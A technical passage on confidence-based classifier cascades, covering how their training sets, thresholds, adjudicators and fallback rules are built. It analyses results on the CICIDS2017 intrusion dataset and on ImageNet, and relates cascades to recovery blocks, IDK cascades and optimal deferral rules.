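Model 0 scores its own training examples, some of which it may have memorized. Alpaydin and Kaynak warned in 1998 that a complex model may be confident about all its training data, so only other data can show where to trust it.

If Model 0 has low confidence on 10% of new sessions but only 2% of those it trained on, the difficult part of 600,000 training sessions contains 12,000 sessions instead of 60,000. Model 0's confidence on these sessions stayed low even after it had trained on them repeatedly, so they are likely to include a higher proportion of ambiguous and mislabeled cases than the sessions Model 1 will receive in use, many of which are uncertain only because they are new.

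Developers can avoid the problem by training Model 0 on one part of the data, using it to score the other part, and building Model 1's training set from the scored part. TIGARS trained Model 0 on half the data, so in principle it could have used the other half for scoring, as long as enough remained for testing.

When data is too scarce to hold any back, developers can use *cross-validation*, as Alpaydin and Kaynak recommended. Temporary models each score the part of the data they did not train on, as in the *CascadeBERT* study, and the final Model 0 then trains on all the data. Using ten parts requires ten extra rounds of training, which takes little compute for a linear model but a great deal for a large network.

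### A mismatch between training and use

A model works best on inputs like those it trained on. The original rule keeps the two fairly similar, since Model 2 trains on examples that both earlier models were unsure of and receives the same kind of input in use. The whole-data variant provides more training data but loses this match.

Suppose Model 0 is unsure of 120,000 of 1.2 million images. Model 1 trains on those and remains unsure of 12,000. It is also unsure of a fifth (216,000) of the other 1,080,000 images, because it never trained on them. Under the variant, Model 2 trains on all the images Model 1 is unsure of, which total 12,000 + 216,000 = 228,000. Only 5% of these are of the kind that will reach Model 2, and Model 0 will answer the rest. Rosales and colleagues acknowledge that the variant biases later models in this way, but they do not resolve the conflict between focused training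 and sufficient data.

Under either rule, using different thresholds in training and at run time can cause a mismatch. If the run-time threshold for U is higher than the training threshold, Model 1 trains on a broad set of examples and then receives only the hardest. If it is lower, Model 1 receives some demands that are easier than anything in its training set. A developer who later adjusts the run-time threshold without retraining Model 1, for example to save computing time, changes the mix of demands it receives but not the examples it learned from.

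The same happens when the developer updates Model 0. Retraining the TIGARS network on twice as much data changed many individual classifications, and it must also have moved many sessions into or out of the uncertain band. Model 1 would then be specialized for the sessions in the old Model 0's uncertain band. A developer who retrains one model in a cascade should therefore rebuild the training sets of all later models.

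### Results on network traffic

Bloomfield and colleagues tried their cascade on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network sessions, and reported that it "brought significant benefits over a single model". They gave no figures for the cascade. The rise in accuracy described earlier came from retraining a single network.

The name Conf-Ensemble comes from an unpublished 2023 manuscript by Abaimov and Popov, which applied the method to network intrusion detection. According to a summary by Rosales and colleagues, the method outperformed boosting on a two-class problem with about 80 features per session. The summary gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the benefit on network traffic is unknown.

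The dataset, CICIDS2017, makes the claim still harder to judge. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it on a test network over five days in 2017, using scripted attacks and simulated users who produced the normal traffic. A program called CICFlowMeter grouped the recorded packets into sessions and described each with about 80 numbers, such as duration and average packet size. The dataset became one of the most widely used in the field. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, counted more than 2,300 citations by April 2023.

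In 2021, a year after the TIGARS report, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found serious faults in the dataset (*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*). An ordinary internet connection ends when both sides have sent a closing signal, but CICFlowMeter ended the session at the first signal and recorded the few remaining packets as a new session with the same label. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

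The labels had another fault. The dataset's creators marked every session between an attacker's and a victim's address during an attack as part of the attack, whatever it contained. Many of these sessions were failed connections that carried no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues repaired the sessions, separated the failed attempts from the real attacks, and trained a random forest, a standard ensemble of decision trees, on both the original and corrected data. For the comparison, they counted failed attempts as harmless. The table gives the forest's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it detected with the share of its alarms that were correct.

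| Class | Sessions before | Sessions after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web attack, password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Web attack, cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Flooding attack (DoS Hulk) | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The overall accuracy was 0.99 both times because the large classes dominate it. In the small classes, much of the apparent difficulty came from errors in the data. The forest detected only 45% of the sessions labelled as botnet in the original version, and most of those sessions contained no botnet communication. After the researchers corrected the data, the same kind of model detected 99% of the botnet sessions without a second model.

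This matters for a cascade because its second model trains on such cases. A failed connection looks much the same whether its label is "attack" or "clean", so a good Model 0 should give it a middling score. On the original data, Model 1 may have trained largely on fragments and empty connections. It could even have learned to tell them apart, since the fragments differ between attack tools in ways unrelated to the attack. The cascade would then score better on the test without detecting real attacks any better.

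An experiment by Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, supports this suspicion. They reran LUCID, a neural network that detects flooding attacks, on the flooding traffic in CICIDS2017, and it was 99.7% accurate. A random forest that used only three features did equally well. All the flooding attacks in the dataset target one web page, so the replies are nearly the same size, and that size never occurs in the normal traffic. Most of the sessions that the two systems misclassified were failed connections. When Flood and colleagues removed these, the three-feature forest made no errors. On this part of the dataset, a second model could only have learned to sort failed connections.

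*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks without the correct label. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found many more errors and concluded that these call the findings of numerous publications into question. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, extracted the sessions again with a new tool, and every algorithm they tested then did better.

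A cascade has little room to improve on single models with the corrected data. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed another 384,774 sessions that were exact duplicates or had conflicting labels. Four models, each used alone, then detected between 99.9% and 100% of the attacks of known types, with false alarms on about 1% of clean sessions. These results are probably too good, because Zaro split the data at random and near-identical sessions from one attack were in both the training and the test data. When the test sessions came from later in each recording, two tree-based models still detected at least 99.5%, but a neural network's detection rate fell to 96.2%. Repeating the TIGARS trial with this stricter split would be more informative than the original trial.

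Rare attacks would still be a problem. The corrected dataset contains 27 cross-site scripting sessions. If Model 0 classified a tenth of them with low confidence, Model 1 would have about three examples of that attack to train on.

### Results on ImageNet

Rosales and colleagues tested Conf-Ensemble on a much harder problem, image classification. Each image consists of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 numbers, compared with about 80 per session in the network data. Every model was a ResNet50, a standard neural network for this task, and all had the same training settings.

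The researchers first built three cascades of two models. All three had the same Model 0, trained on the 1.2 million training images. They trained Model 1 on the images for which Model 0's U was above 0.2 in the first cascade, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. They ran each cascade with four run-time thresholds (0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01) and two fallback rules. When neither model was confident about an image, the cascade used either the last model's answer or the more confident model's answer, depending on the rule.

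None of these 24 combinations was more accurate than Model 0 alone. The best training threshold was the lowest, 0.01, which gives Model 1 the most training images and so makes its training most similar to Model 0's. The best run-time threshold was the highest, 0.4, which sends Model 1 the fewest images because Model 0 answers everything except images with a top probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Using the most confident model's answer was consistently better than using the last model's. If Model 1 had specialized in difficult images, its answers on those images should have been better. Rosales and colleagues conclude that the later models were, on average, no better suited to the difficult images than the earlier ones.

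To find out why, they ran each version of Model 1 on the entire training set and sorted its answers by confidence. Versions trained with a higher threshold gave fewer confident right answers and more confident wrong ones. Part of this effect was to be expected, because the entire training set includes the easy images that the split had kept from Model 1. In use, Model 0 would answer most of those. Counting only the images that Model 0 passes on would have shown more directly whether Model 1 had learned the difficult cases.

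The researchers then added a third model to the best of the three cascades, choosing its training images with the whole-data variant and again using a threshold of 0.01. At a run-time threshold of 0.2, the three models together were 0.10% more accurate than Model 0. The best run-time threshold was no longer the highest, which suggests that the later models had begun to contribute.

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a gain of 0.10 percentage points is 50 images, and Rosales and colleagues call it insignificant. The cascade must have corrected some of Model 0's errors and introduced new ones, with 50 more corrections than new errors. By the usual 95% standard, this surplus is distinguishable from chance only if corrections and new errors total fewer than about 650. The total is probably higher, since Model 0 passed on every image with a top probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The result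 is also the best of several settings, and a different random starting point for training might have changed it by the same amount.

It is also unclear which change produced the gain, because the third cascade both added a model and switched to the whole-data variant. A three-model cascade under the original rule would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't build one.

Cascades with lower training or run-time thresholds tended to be better calibrated. Two-model cascades, however, were more accurate with higher run-time thresholds, so a developer who needs trustworthy confidence scores might accept a small loss of accuracy to get them.

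Rosales and colleagues give two possible reasons why more training data helped. Small sets of difficult images may not be enough to learn 1,000 classes, even if every label is right. Wrong labels may also have accumulated among the difficult images. For their estimate that 3% of labels are wrong, they cite a study of errors in test sets, so the figure for the training set could be quite different.

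The experiment does not show which of the two reasons is correct. A simple control would be to train another Model 1 on randomly selected images, equal in number to the difficult ones. If it did just as badly on the images that Model 0 passes on, the size of the training set would be the cause. If it did better, the cause would be the labels or the content of the difficult images.

Difficult images may also have too little in common for a specialist to learn from. A blurred photograph of a dog and a sharp photograph of a rare beetle can both have a top probability of 0.5, yet training on one helps little with the other. In another TIGARS trial, Bloomfield and colleagues used one model to detect whether a small radio-controlled car was on a straight or in a corner, and a separate model to steer in each situation. In early offline tests, this did significantly better than a single model, although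 the first model sometimes sent inputs to the wrong specialist. All corners call for similar steering, so the corner specialist had a coherent task. Conf-Ensemble's Model 1, by contrast, trains on examples whose only known common feature is that Model 0 classified them with low confidence.

The method may be better suited to tables of measurements than to photographs. Zoppi and Popov point out that data from monitoring computer systems usually has far more rows than features, and rarely more than a few hundred features. If 10% of examples are difficult, a dataset of a million sessions with 80 features has 1,250 difficult sessions per feature, whereas ImageNet's 1.2 million images would provide less than one difficult image per input number. The comparison is crude, because neighboring pixels carry much of the same information, but it agrees with the results so far. Zoppi and Popov found that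 ConfBoost, which also trains each new model on low-confidence examples, was more accurate on a range of tabular datasets than the single classifiers they built it from.

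## How the adjudicator reaches one answer

A cascade may run several models on a demand, but it has to return one answer. The *adjudicator* is the rule that turns the models' outputs into that answer. In a confidence-based cascade, it also determines when the cascade stops, because it checks each model's confidence score before the next model runs.

### The TIGARS truth table

Bloomfield and colleagues define their adjudicator with a truth table for three models, which all treat scores from a to b as uncertain. If Model 0's score is below a, the output is "attack", and if it is above b, the output is "clean". Otherwise Model 1 scores the session under the same rule, and if its score is also uncertain, Model 2 scores it. Model 2 is last, so its output is final even if its score is uncertain.

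| Model 0's score | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| below a | not run | not run | 0 (attack) |
| above b | not run | not run | 1 (clean) |
| a to b | below a | not run | 0 (attack) |
| a to b | above b | not run | 1 (clean) |
| a to b | a to b | below a | 0 (attack) |
| a to b | a to b | above b | 1 (clean) |
| a to b | a to b | a to b | Model 2's score |

In the last row, the output is a number between a and b instead of a class. The system that receives it still has to convert the number into an action, most simply by treating scores above 0.5 as clean.

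Three invented sessions show how the table works with a band from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Session | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.03 | not run | not run | attack, from Model 0 |
| Q | 0.62 | 0.95 | not run | clean, from Model 1 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70, from Model 2 |

For session R, the adjudicator ignores Model 0's score of 0.20, although it is further from the decision boundary than either of the later scores. Once a demand passes to another model, the earlier scores no longer count. This discards information, but it means that every answer comes from a single model, so an engineer investigating a wrong answer knows which model to examine.

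### How the errors add up

Since exactly one model answers each demand, the cascade's probability of failure on demand is a sum over the models:

P(failure) = Σₛ P(the demand reaches Model s, Model s answers it, and the answer is wrong).

Each term is the product rₛ × kₛ × eₛ, where rₛ is the share of all demands that reach Model s, kₛ is the share of those that the model answers, and eₛ is the share of its answers that are wrong. Every demand reaches Model 0, so r₀ is 1. The last model answers everything it receives, so its k is 1.

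Suppose that a cascade classifies 10,000 sessions with these results:

| Model | Sessions received | Sessions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate of its answers | Contribution to P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Model 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 35 | 5% | 0.35% |
| Model 2 | 300 | 300 | 75 | 25% | 0.75% |
| Cascade | 10,000 | 10,000 | 155 | 1.55% | 1.55% |

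Used alone, Model 0 would make 295 errors: 45 on the sessions it kept and 250 on the 1,000 it passed on. The cascade makes 155. It adds only 1,000 + 300 = 1,300 model runs to Model 0's 10,000, for an average of 1.13 runs per session.

Nearly half of the remaining errors come from Model 2, which answers only 3% of the sessions. The table doesn't show whether Model 2 helps, because that depends on how many errors the earlier models would have made on the same 300 sessions. If Model 0 made 90 of its 250 errors on those sessions, Model 2's 75 errors would be an improvement, but if it made only 60 there, the cascade would make fewer errors by using Model 0's answers. Developers should make this comparison for each later model on test sessions that reach it, because Model 1's accuracy on all traffic, for example, is a poor guide to its accuracy on the tenth that is hardest for Model 0.

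### Setting the limits of the band

The limits a and b need not be equally far from 0.5. A score near 1 means clean, so b controls how readily the cascade accepts "clean", and wrongly accepting "clean" means missing an attack. Likewise, a controls how readily it accepts "attack", and wrongly accepting "attack" causes a false alarm. An operator who is more concerned about missed attacks than false alarms should move b closer to 1 and can leave a unchanged.

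How far to move the thresholds depends on the loss assigned to each error. Suppose that a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed attack has a loss of 20, and passing a session on has a loss of 0.1. The last figure covers computing and the errors that later models are likely to make. If Model 0 is calibrated, its score s is the probability that the session is clean.

- Accepting "attack" has an expected cost of s × 1, which is less than 0.1 when s is below 0.1. This gives a = 0.1.
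- Accepting "clean" has an expected cost of (1 − s) × 20, which is less than 0.1 when s is above 0.995. This gives b = 0.995.

With the symmetric band from 0.1 to 0.9, the cascade would accept "clean" at a score just above 0.9, where the expected cost of that answer is about 2 units, twenty times the cost of asking Model 1. Conf-Ensemble's uncertainty score U always gives a symmetric band, so it can't reflect this difference in costs. The calculation is still simplified, because passing on a very difficult session costs more than passing on an easier one.

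The same costs apply when Model 2 gives the final answer. For session R, with a score of 0.70, answering "clean" has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6 units, and answering "attack" has an expected cost of 0.7 units. The receiving system should therefore raise an alarm, even though the score is above 0.5. With these costs, it should accept "clean" only if the score is above 20/21, or about 0.95. This is a good reason for the adjudicator to output Model 2's score instead of rounding it to a class.

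A high b can add a lot of computation on a network where most sessions are clean, because many of those sessions will score between 0.9 and 0.995. It also helps only if missed attacks tend to score lower than truly clean sessions. The intrusion-detection study by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, which used a different confidence measure, found almost no such relationship for missed attacks.

Some cascades make the band completely one-sided. *Physical Representation-based Predicate Optimization for a Visual Analytics Database* (2018) gives face detection as an example. If most images contain no face, a fast first classifier can eliminate most of them, and only the few with a face go on to slower classifiers. A network monitor built this way would accept "clean" from Model 0 and send every alarm to Model 1. That would reduce false alarms, but no later model could catch an attack that Model 0 missed.

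Developers can change the confidence thresholds without retraining a model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes this as an advantage of confidence-based cascades. It also examines when low confidence is a poor reason to defer. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) notes that a cascade of n models needs only n − 1 thresholds, because the last model answers however uncertain it is.

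*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a cascade of three models to check whether a language model's output contains unsupported statements. As with delegating classifiers, the thresholds are set by the share of items to pass on. The first and second models each pass on between 0% and 50% of the items they receive, in steps of 10 percentage points. If the first passes on nothing, the second model's setting has no effect, so there are 31 different cascades. The researchers chose the best one on the same items they used to evaluate it, and they warn that its result is therefore optimistic. Developers should likewise choose a and b on one set of demands and test them on another.

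### Errors, cost and delay

Widening the band passes more of Model 0's errors to the later models, but with diminishing returns. In the 10,000-session example, passing on the first 1,000 sessions removed 140 errors for 1,300 extra model runs, or about nine runs per error. Suppose a wider band passes on another 1,000 sessions, which include 15 of Model 0's 45 remaining errors. Even if the later models classified all of these sessions correctly, removing each error would take at least 67 runs.

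The change could also lower accuracy, because Model 0 is already right on 98.5% of the additional sessions. Model 1 would have to do better than that on sessions easier than those it was trained for. At the extreme, a band from 0 to 1 sends every demand through all three models and uses only Model 2's answer. The cascades in *Wisdom of Committees* would instead become an ordinary ensemble, because they combine the outputs of the models they have run.

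Some sessions can wait a long time for an answer even when the average time is low. If each model takes 10 milliseconds, 90% of the sessions in the example get an answer after 10 milliseconds, 7% after 20 and 3% after 30. The average is 11.3 milliseconds, but the worst case is 30. Narrowing the band lowers the average without changing the worst case, as long as any demand can still reach Model 2.

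Difficult demands may also arrive together. In fog, a car's camera might produce one uncertain image after another, keeping the delay near its maximum for minutes. Rosales and colleagues note that the run-time thresholds can change while the system runs. A network monitor could therefore narrow its band when traffic is heavy, but this would mean more errors from Model 0.

Running all three models at once would cut the worst-case delay to about 10 milliseconds, given enough processors. But every session would then require three model runs, so the cascade would no longer save computation.

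### When no model is confident

The *fallback rule* determines the answer when every model's score lies inside the band. TIGARS uses the last model's output, but there are several alternatives. They can disagree even on a single session, as they do on session R, where the scores were 0.20, 0.75 and 0.70:

| Fallback rule | Score used | Answer with a boundary of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last model | 0.70 | clean |
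| Most confident model | 0.20 | attack |
| Average of all models | 0.55 | clean |
| Refusal | none | a person or a safe default decides |

Using the last model's answer makes sense if training on difficult cases has made that model the most accurate on them. Training apparently did not have this effect on ImageNet, since using the most confident model's answer consistently gave better results.

The most-confident rule compares all the scores, but its answer depends only on the highest one. It works well if the models' confidence scores are equally reliable, but badly if one model often assigns high confidence to wrong answers. Averaging is less sensitive to one bad score, and it also needs no extra computing because every model has already run. But it gives a specialist no more weight than the models that passed the demand to it.

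Weighting the average by confidence changes little when there are only two classes. Zoppi and Popov offer this weighting in ConfBoost, which averages its models' outputs instead of stopping at the first confident one. Their default measure of confidence is the top probability, which with two classes always lies between 0.5 and 1, so no model can count more than twice as much as another. For session R the weights are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and weighting moves the average only from 0.55 to 0.54.

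Refusal avoids a guess but leaves the decision to someone else. If the cascade in the example referred Model 2's 300 sessions to a security analyst, the two remaining models would make 80 errors on the other 9,700 sessions. At two minutes per session, the analyst would need ten hours. If the analyst were wrong on 5% of the referred sessions, the total would be 95 errors instead of 155. As a compromise, the cascade could accept Model 2's answer when its score is outside the band and refer only the rest, which would take less of the analyst's time.

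In a moving vehicle there may be no time for a person to decide, and stopping isn't always safe. The TIGARS test vehicle, a modified golf cart, made an emergency stop when its speed control failed. Bloomfield and colleagues list needless stops as a hazard and note that stopping in the middle of a junction is dangerous. A vehicle that stopped whenever its cascade was uncertain would create the same hazard.

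### Why scores from different models may not be comparable

The most-confident and averaging rules treat a score of 0.8 from one model as equivalent to 0.8 from another. In theory the scores could be equivalent even though the models have different training sets. Model 1 trains on sessions selected by Model 0's score, and that score depends only on a session's features. If 70% of sessions with certain features are attacks, the proportion is still 70% after selection, so a perfect Model 1 would give them the same probability as a perfect Model 0.

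Real models fall short of this for several reasons. Model 1 has fewer training examples and can memorize more of them, which tends to make it overconfident. If Model 0 has memorized some labels, its scores on the training data depend on the labels as well as the features, so selecting examples by those scores distorts the label proportions. Developers may also rebalance a small training set so that rare attacks make up a larger share, which shifts all the model's scores toward "attack".

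Suppose Model 0 gives "attack" a probability of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time at that score, while Model 1 gives "clean" 0.85 but is right only 65% of the time at that score. The most-confident rule chooses Model 1's answer, although Model 0's is more likely to be right. Over many inputs, the rule favors the model whose confidence most exceeds its accuracy.

Developers can correct this by calibrating each model separately on held-out demands that reach it. Such demands are scarce for the last model. In the example, developers need 10,000 labeled sessions to obtain 300 for Model 2.

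Stretching the scores to a common range is not enough. In *Merging Classifiers for Improved Information Retrieval*, Hulth, Asker and Karlgren (1999) combined the results of four text-search methods, whose scores all lay between about 0.40 and 0.48. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 did not improve the results. Rescaling does not show how often a document with a given score is relevant.

Another option is to train a separate network to judge the answers, as Yu and Horng (2022) did in *CLCNet*. Their network uses a classifier's output scores to estimate the probability that its answer is right. It accepts score lists of any length, so one network could in principle assess every model in a cascade. However, it would have trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one when both come with the same scores.

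### Ordered classifiers and recovery blocks

Consulting classifiers in order until one is confident is more than twenty years older than TIGARS. *Ensembles as a Sequence of Classifiers* (Asker and Maclin, 1997) describes SEQUEL, a system built to find volcanoes in radar images of Venus. Each classifier on SEQUEL's list has its own confidence threshold. If no classifier's confidence exceeds its threshold, the system averages the predictions of all of them. SEQUEL did better than each classifier alone and than a plain average of all the classifiers.

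Asker and Maclin call the choice of thresholds the key to the method, and Hulth and colleagues describe the procedure for choosing them. It sorts each classifier's answers by score and counts how many are right before the first mistake. If one classifier's 40 highest-scoring answers are right and the next is wrong, while another's first mistake comes after 25 right answers, the first goes to the top of the list of classifiers. Its threshold is the score of its 40th answer. The procedure then removes those 40 examples from every classifier's answers and repeats the comparison.

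Because SEQUEL removes the examples that earlier classifiers answer, each threshold depends only on the examples that remain. These are also the examples that matter in a TIGARS cascade. SEQUEL orders classifiers and sets their thresholds, whereas TIGARS trains each new model on the demands left over by the previous one.

Stopping at the first mistake makes the thresholds fragile. When Hulth and colleagues used SEQUEL to merge the four text-search methods, they set the thresholds on 40 queries and tested them on 10. No merged list was better than the best single method. The researchers suggest that the procedure favored the strongest method and dropped a method as soon as it returned one irrelevant document. Merging could have helped, since all four methods together found 3,408 relevant documents and the most productive one found 2,918. In network data, a single mislabeled session with a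 high score could also spoil a threshold. A rule that tolerates a small error rate, such as 0.5%, would be more robust.

The *recovery block* is a similar design that safety engineers use for ordinary software. A main program computes a result, and an acceptance test checks it. If the result fails the test, the system restores the state it had before the program ran and tries an alternative program. If every alternative fails, the block reports an error. Zoppi and Popov mention both recovery blocks and delegating classifiers as schemes that can reject a result.

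A cascade uses the confidence check as its acceptance test. It has no state to restore, since classifying a session changes nothing outside the model. But the test is much weaker than a good acceptance test in conventional software. A few lines of separate code can check a sorting program's output by confirming that the items are in order. There is no similarly simple check for whether a session is an attack, so the cascade relies on a score from the same model that produced the answer. A defect that causes a wrong answer may also cause high confidence in it.

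Unlike a recovery block, which would report an error if the final output failed its check, the TIGARS cascade accepts Model 2's output even if the score fails the confidence check. Developers who want the stricter behavior can set the fallback rule to refuse to answer.

### IDK cascades and deadlines

Researchers in real-time computing study a closely related design, in which a classifier can output "I don't know" (IDK). *IDK Cascades* (2017) adds a small extra classifier to each existing model to decide when it should do so. The models run in order of increasing accuracy and computation, and the last one always outputs a class. The main aim is to save time compared with running the largest model on every input. A TIGARS cascade usually has models of equal size, so it takes longer than Model 0 alone and is worth using only if it is more accurate.

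In *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines*, Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022) calculate the average time by multiplying each model's running time by the probability that an input reaches it, then adding the results. In their example, a fast classifier takes 5 time units and answers 60% of inputs, and a slow one takes 10 and answers all of them. Running the fast one first takes 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 units on average, compared with 10 for the slow one alone, but the worst case rises from 10 to 15. With a deadline of 12 units, the system would have to use the slow classifier alone, despite its higher average.

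Adding another fast classifier can make the cascade slower. Baruah and colleagues consider one that takes 3 units and answers 20% of inputs, independently of the first. Placing it second raises the average running time from 9 to 9.4, and placing it first raises it to 10.2. They prove that, when classifiers are independent, the fastest order is from the lowest to the highest ratio of running time to probability of answering. The ratios are 5/0.6 = 8.3 for the first classifier, 3/0.2 = 15 for the added one and 10 for the slow one. Since the slow classifier has to come last, adding any classifier with a ratio above 10 increases the average running time.

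Assuming independence is usually too optimistic for models, as it is for programs. Baruah and colleagues also analyze the opposite extreme, where the stronger classifier answers everything the weaker one does and more. If the two answer 60% and 80% of all inputs, the stronger one answers only (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 50% of those the weaker one passes on. Most real pairs fall between these extremes. In *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences* (2023), Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues therefore measure how often each combination of classifiers answers and use that to calculate the best order. They point out that even sound and vision classifiers can fail together, since a barrier can hide a moving object and muffle its noise.

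These calculations count any answer other than IDK as a success, even if it is wrong. A cascade could therefore have a short average time and a high probability of failure, so developers need to calculate both. Abdelzaher and colleagues also allow the cascade to leave some inputs unclassified, provided that it answers a required share, such as 92.5%. Other designs send these inputs to a person. Baruah and colleagues suggest that the driver of a partly automated car could read a half-hidden speed sign, but the driver's answer would also have to arrive in time. The deadline can be strict. *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty*, by Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, gives the example of a vehicle that must keep checking that the area ahead is free of hazards.

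The later paper *Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification* (Baruah, Bate and colleagues, 2024) describes cascades that still classify correctly by the deadline when some classifiers give a wrong class. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers* (Baruah and Burns) presents a faster version of this approach. To tolerate one faulty classifier, the system accepts a class only when two classifiers agree on it. If they disagree, or too few give an answer, a trusted final classifier decides. Two classifiers that share a weakness, such as the same sensor, can't confirm each other's answers. Under that rule, three TIGARS models that all read the same session data might be unable to confirm one another's answers.

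Baruah and Burns also drop the fixed order. In their deliberately artificial example, four classifiers take 1, 48, 25 and 25 time units. On half of the inputs only the first two answer, and on the other half only the last two. A fixed order takes 49 units in the first case and 99 in the second, an average of 74. But if the first classifier answers IDK, the second will too, so the system can skip to the third. The two cases then take 49 and 51 units, an average of 50.

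The flexible order is faster and also makes deadlines easier to meet. The system must always have enough time left to run the trusted classifier, which takes 500 units in the example. The fixed order with all four classifiers therefore needs a deadline of at least 599 units, compared with 551 for the flexible order. The flexible order requires a table, prepared in advance, of what to run next in every situation. Each classifier may have answered, declined or not yet run, so four classifiers need 3⁴ = 81 entries and ten would need 59,049.

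## When low confidence is a good reason to ask another model

A confidence threshold uses only the score of the model that has just run. Passing an input on improves the result only if the next model is more likely to answer it correctly, and a low score from the first model doesn't guarantee that. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the best possible deferral rule for two models and used it to work out when a threshold is good enough.

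### The best possible rule

For a demand x, let p₀(x) be the chance that Model 0 answers correctly and p₁(x) the chance that Model 1 does. Let c be the cost of asking Model 1, measured in accuracy. A cost of 0.05 means that the operator would accept up to 20 extra model runs to correct one error. The best rule passes x on exactly when

p₁(x) − p₀(x) > c.

This follows from a comparison with a system that uses Model 0 for everything. Passing x on changes the chance of an error from 1 − p₀(x) to 1 − p₁(x) and adds the cost c, so the expected loss changes by p₀(x) − p₁(x) + c. Because the decision about one demand doesn't affect any other, the total loss is lowest if the system passes on every demand for which this change is negative and keeps the rest.

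Two demands show what a confidence threshold leaves out. Suppose that c is 0.05 and that Model 0 is calibrated, so its confidence equals its chance of being right.

| Demand | Model 0 right | Model 1 right | Gain from asking | Threshold of 0.7 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.01 | passes it on | keeps it |
| B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 | keeps it | passes it on |

With 100 demands of each kind, the threshold gives 136 right answers on average (56 on A and 80 on B), and the best rule gives 152 (55 on A and 97 on B). Both run Model 1 100 times. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold high enough to pass on B also passes on A, which would give 153 right answers but take 200 runs of Model 1.

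The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the gain and the cost. Passing A to the second model loses 0.04, and failing to pass B loses 0.12. Poor deferral decisions therefore do little harm when the two models are about equally accurate and the second has a low running cost. With more than two models, the best choice for each input is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

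In practice, nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for a new demand. Model 0's score can serve as an estimate of p₀, but getting Model 1's score requires running Model 1, which is the computation we want to avoid. A confidence threshold avoids this problem by ignoring p₁.

### When a threshold is enough

A threshold on p₀ does as well as the best rule if the gain from asking Model 1 always rises as Model 0's chance of being right falls. For example, if Model 1 is right 95% of the time on every demand, the gain is 0.95 − p₀, which is largest where Model 0's confidence is lowest. The condition also holds if Model 1 halves Model 0's chance of error on every demand, since the gain is then (1 − p₀)/2. Demands A and B violate the condition because Model 1's confidence on A is almost as low as Model 0's.

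Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the first case on handwritten digits, with a tiny network followed by a much larger and highly accurate one. The threshold did about as well as more elaborate rules. It was also hard to beat on ImageNet with two general-purpose networks, although the second was far from perfect. If both models estimate the class probabilities well, Model 0's output contains most of the information that could help predict whether Model 1 will be right.

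### Specialists, wrong labels and changed data

The threshold did worse when the second model was a specialist. In another ImageNet experiment, the first model was a small general network, and the second was a larger one trained on every image from the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the other images. The threshold worked well when the second model was a generalist trained on all the other images. When the second model was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, it was a dog specialist, but the threshold still sent it many pictures of other things that the first model was uncertain about. A rule that compared the two models' confidence was more accurate because it sent mostly dog pictures to the second model.

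That rule requires running both models on every image, and comparing their confidence scores can favor the wrong one. For example, a network trained only on dogs could be highly confident about an image with no dog in it.

A confidence threshold can also waste runs of the second model when training labels are wrong. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Neither model could learn those classes, so the first had low confidence on them and the second did no better. Much of the limited number of second-model runs still went to these images. The researchers found the same problem on another image dataset in which 60% of the labels were wrong.

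A confidence threshold can also fail when class frequencies change after training. In a third experiment, some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger second network was more accurate on the classes that were rare in training, so passing on images from those classes brought the largest gains. The first model's confidence did not identify these images well enough.

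### Learning when to defer

Developers can estimate the gain without running Model 1 on every new demand. The method that Jitkrittum and colleagues found most useful has four steps:

1. Run both models on labeled demands that neither trained on.
2. Give each demand a target of +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.
3. Train a small network to predict this target from the first model's output.
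4. At run time, pass a demand on if the predicted value exceeds c.

The average target for inputs with similar outputs estimates p₁ − p₀, the quantity in the best rule. The small network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, and took the first model's entropy, ten highest probabilities and predicted class. The researchers held out 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 and 10,000 from ImageNet for training.

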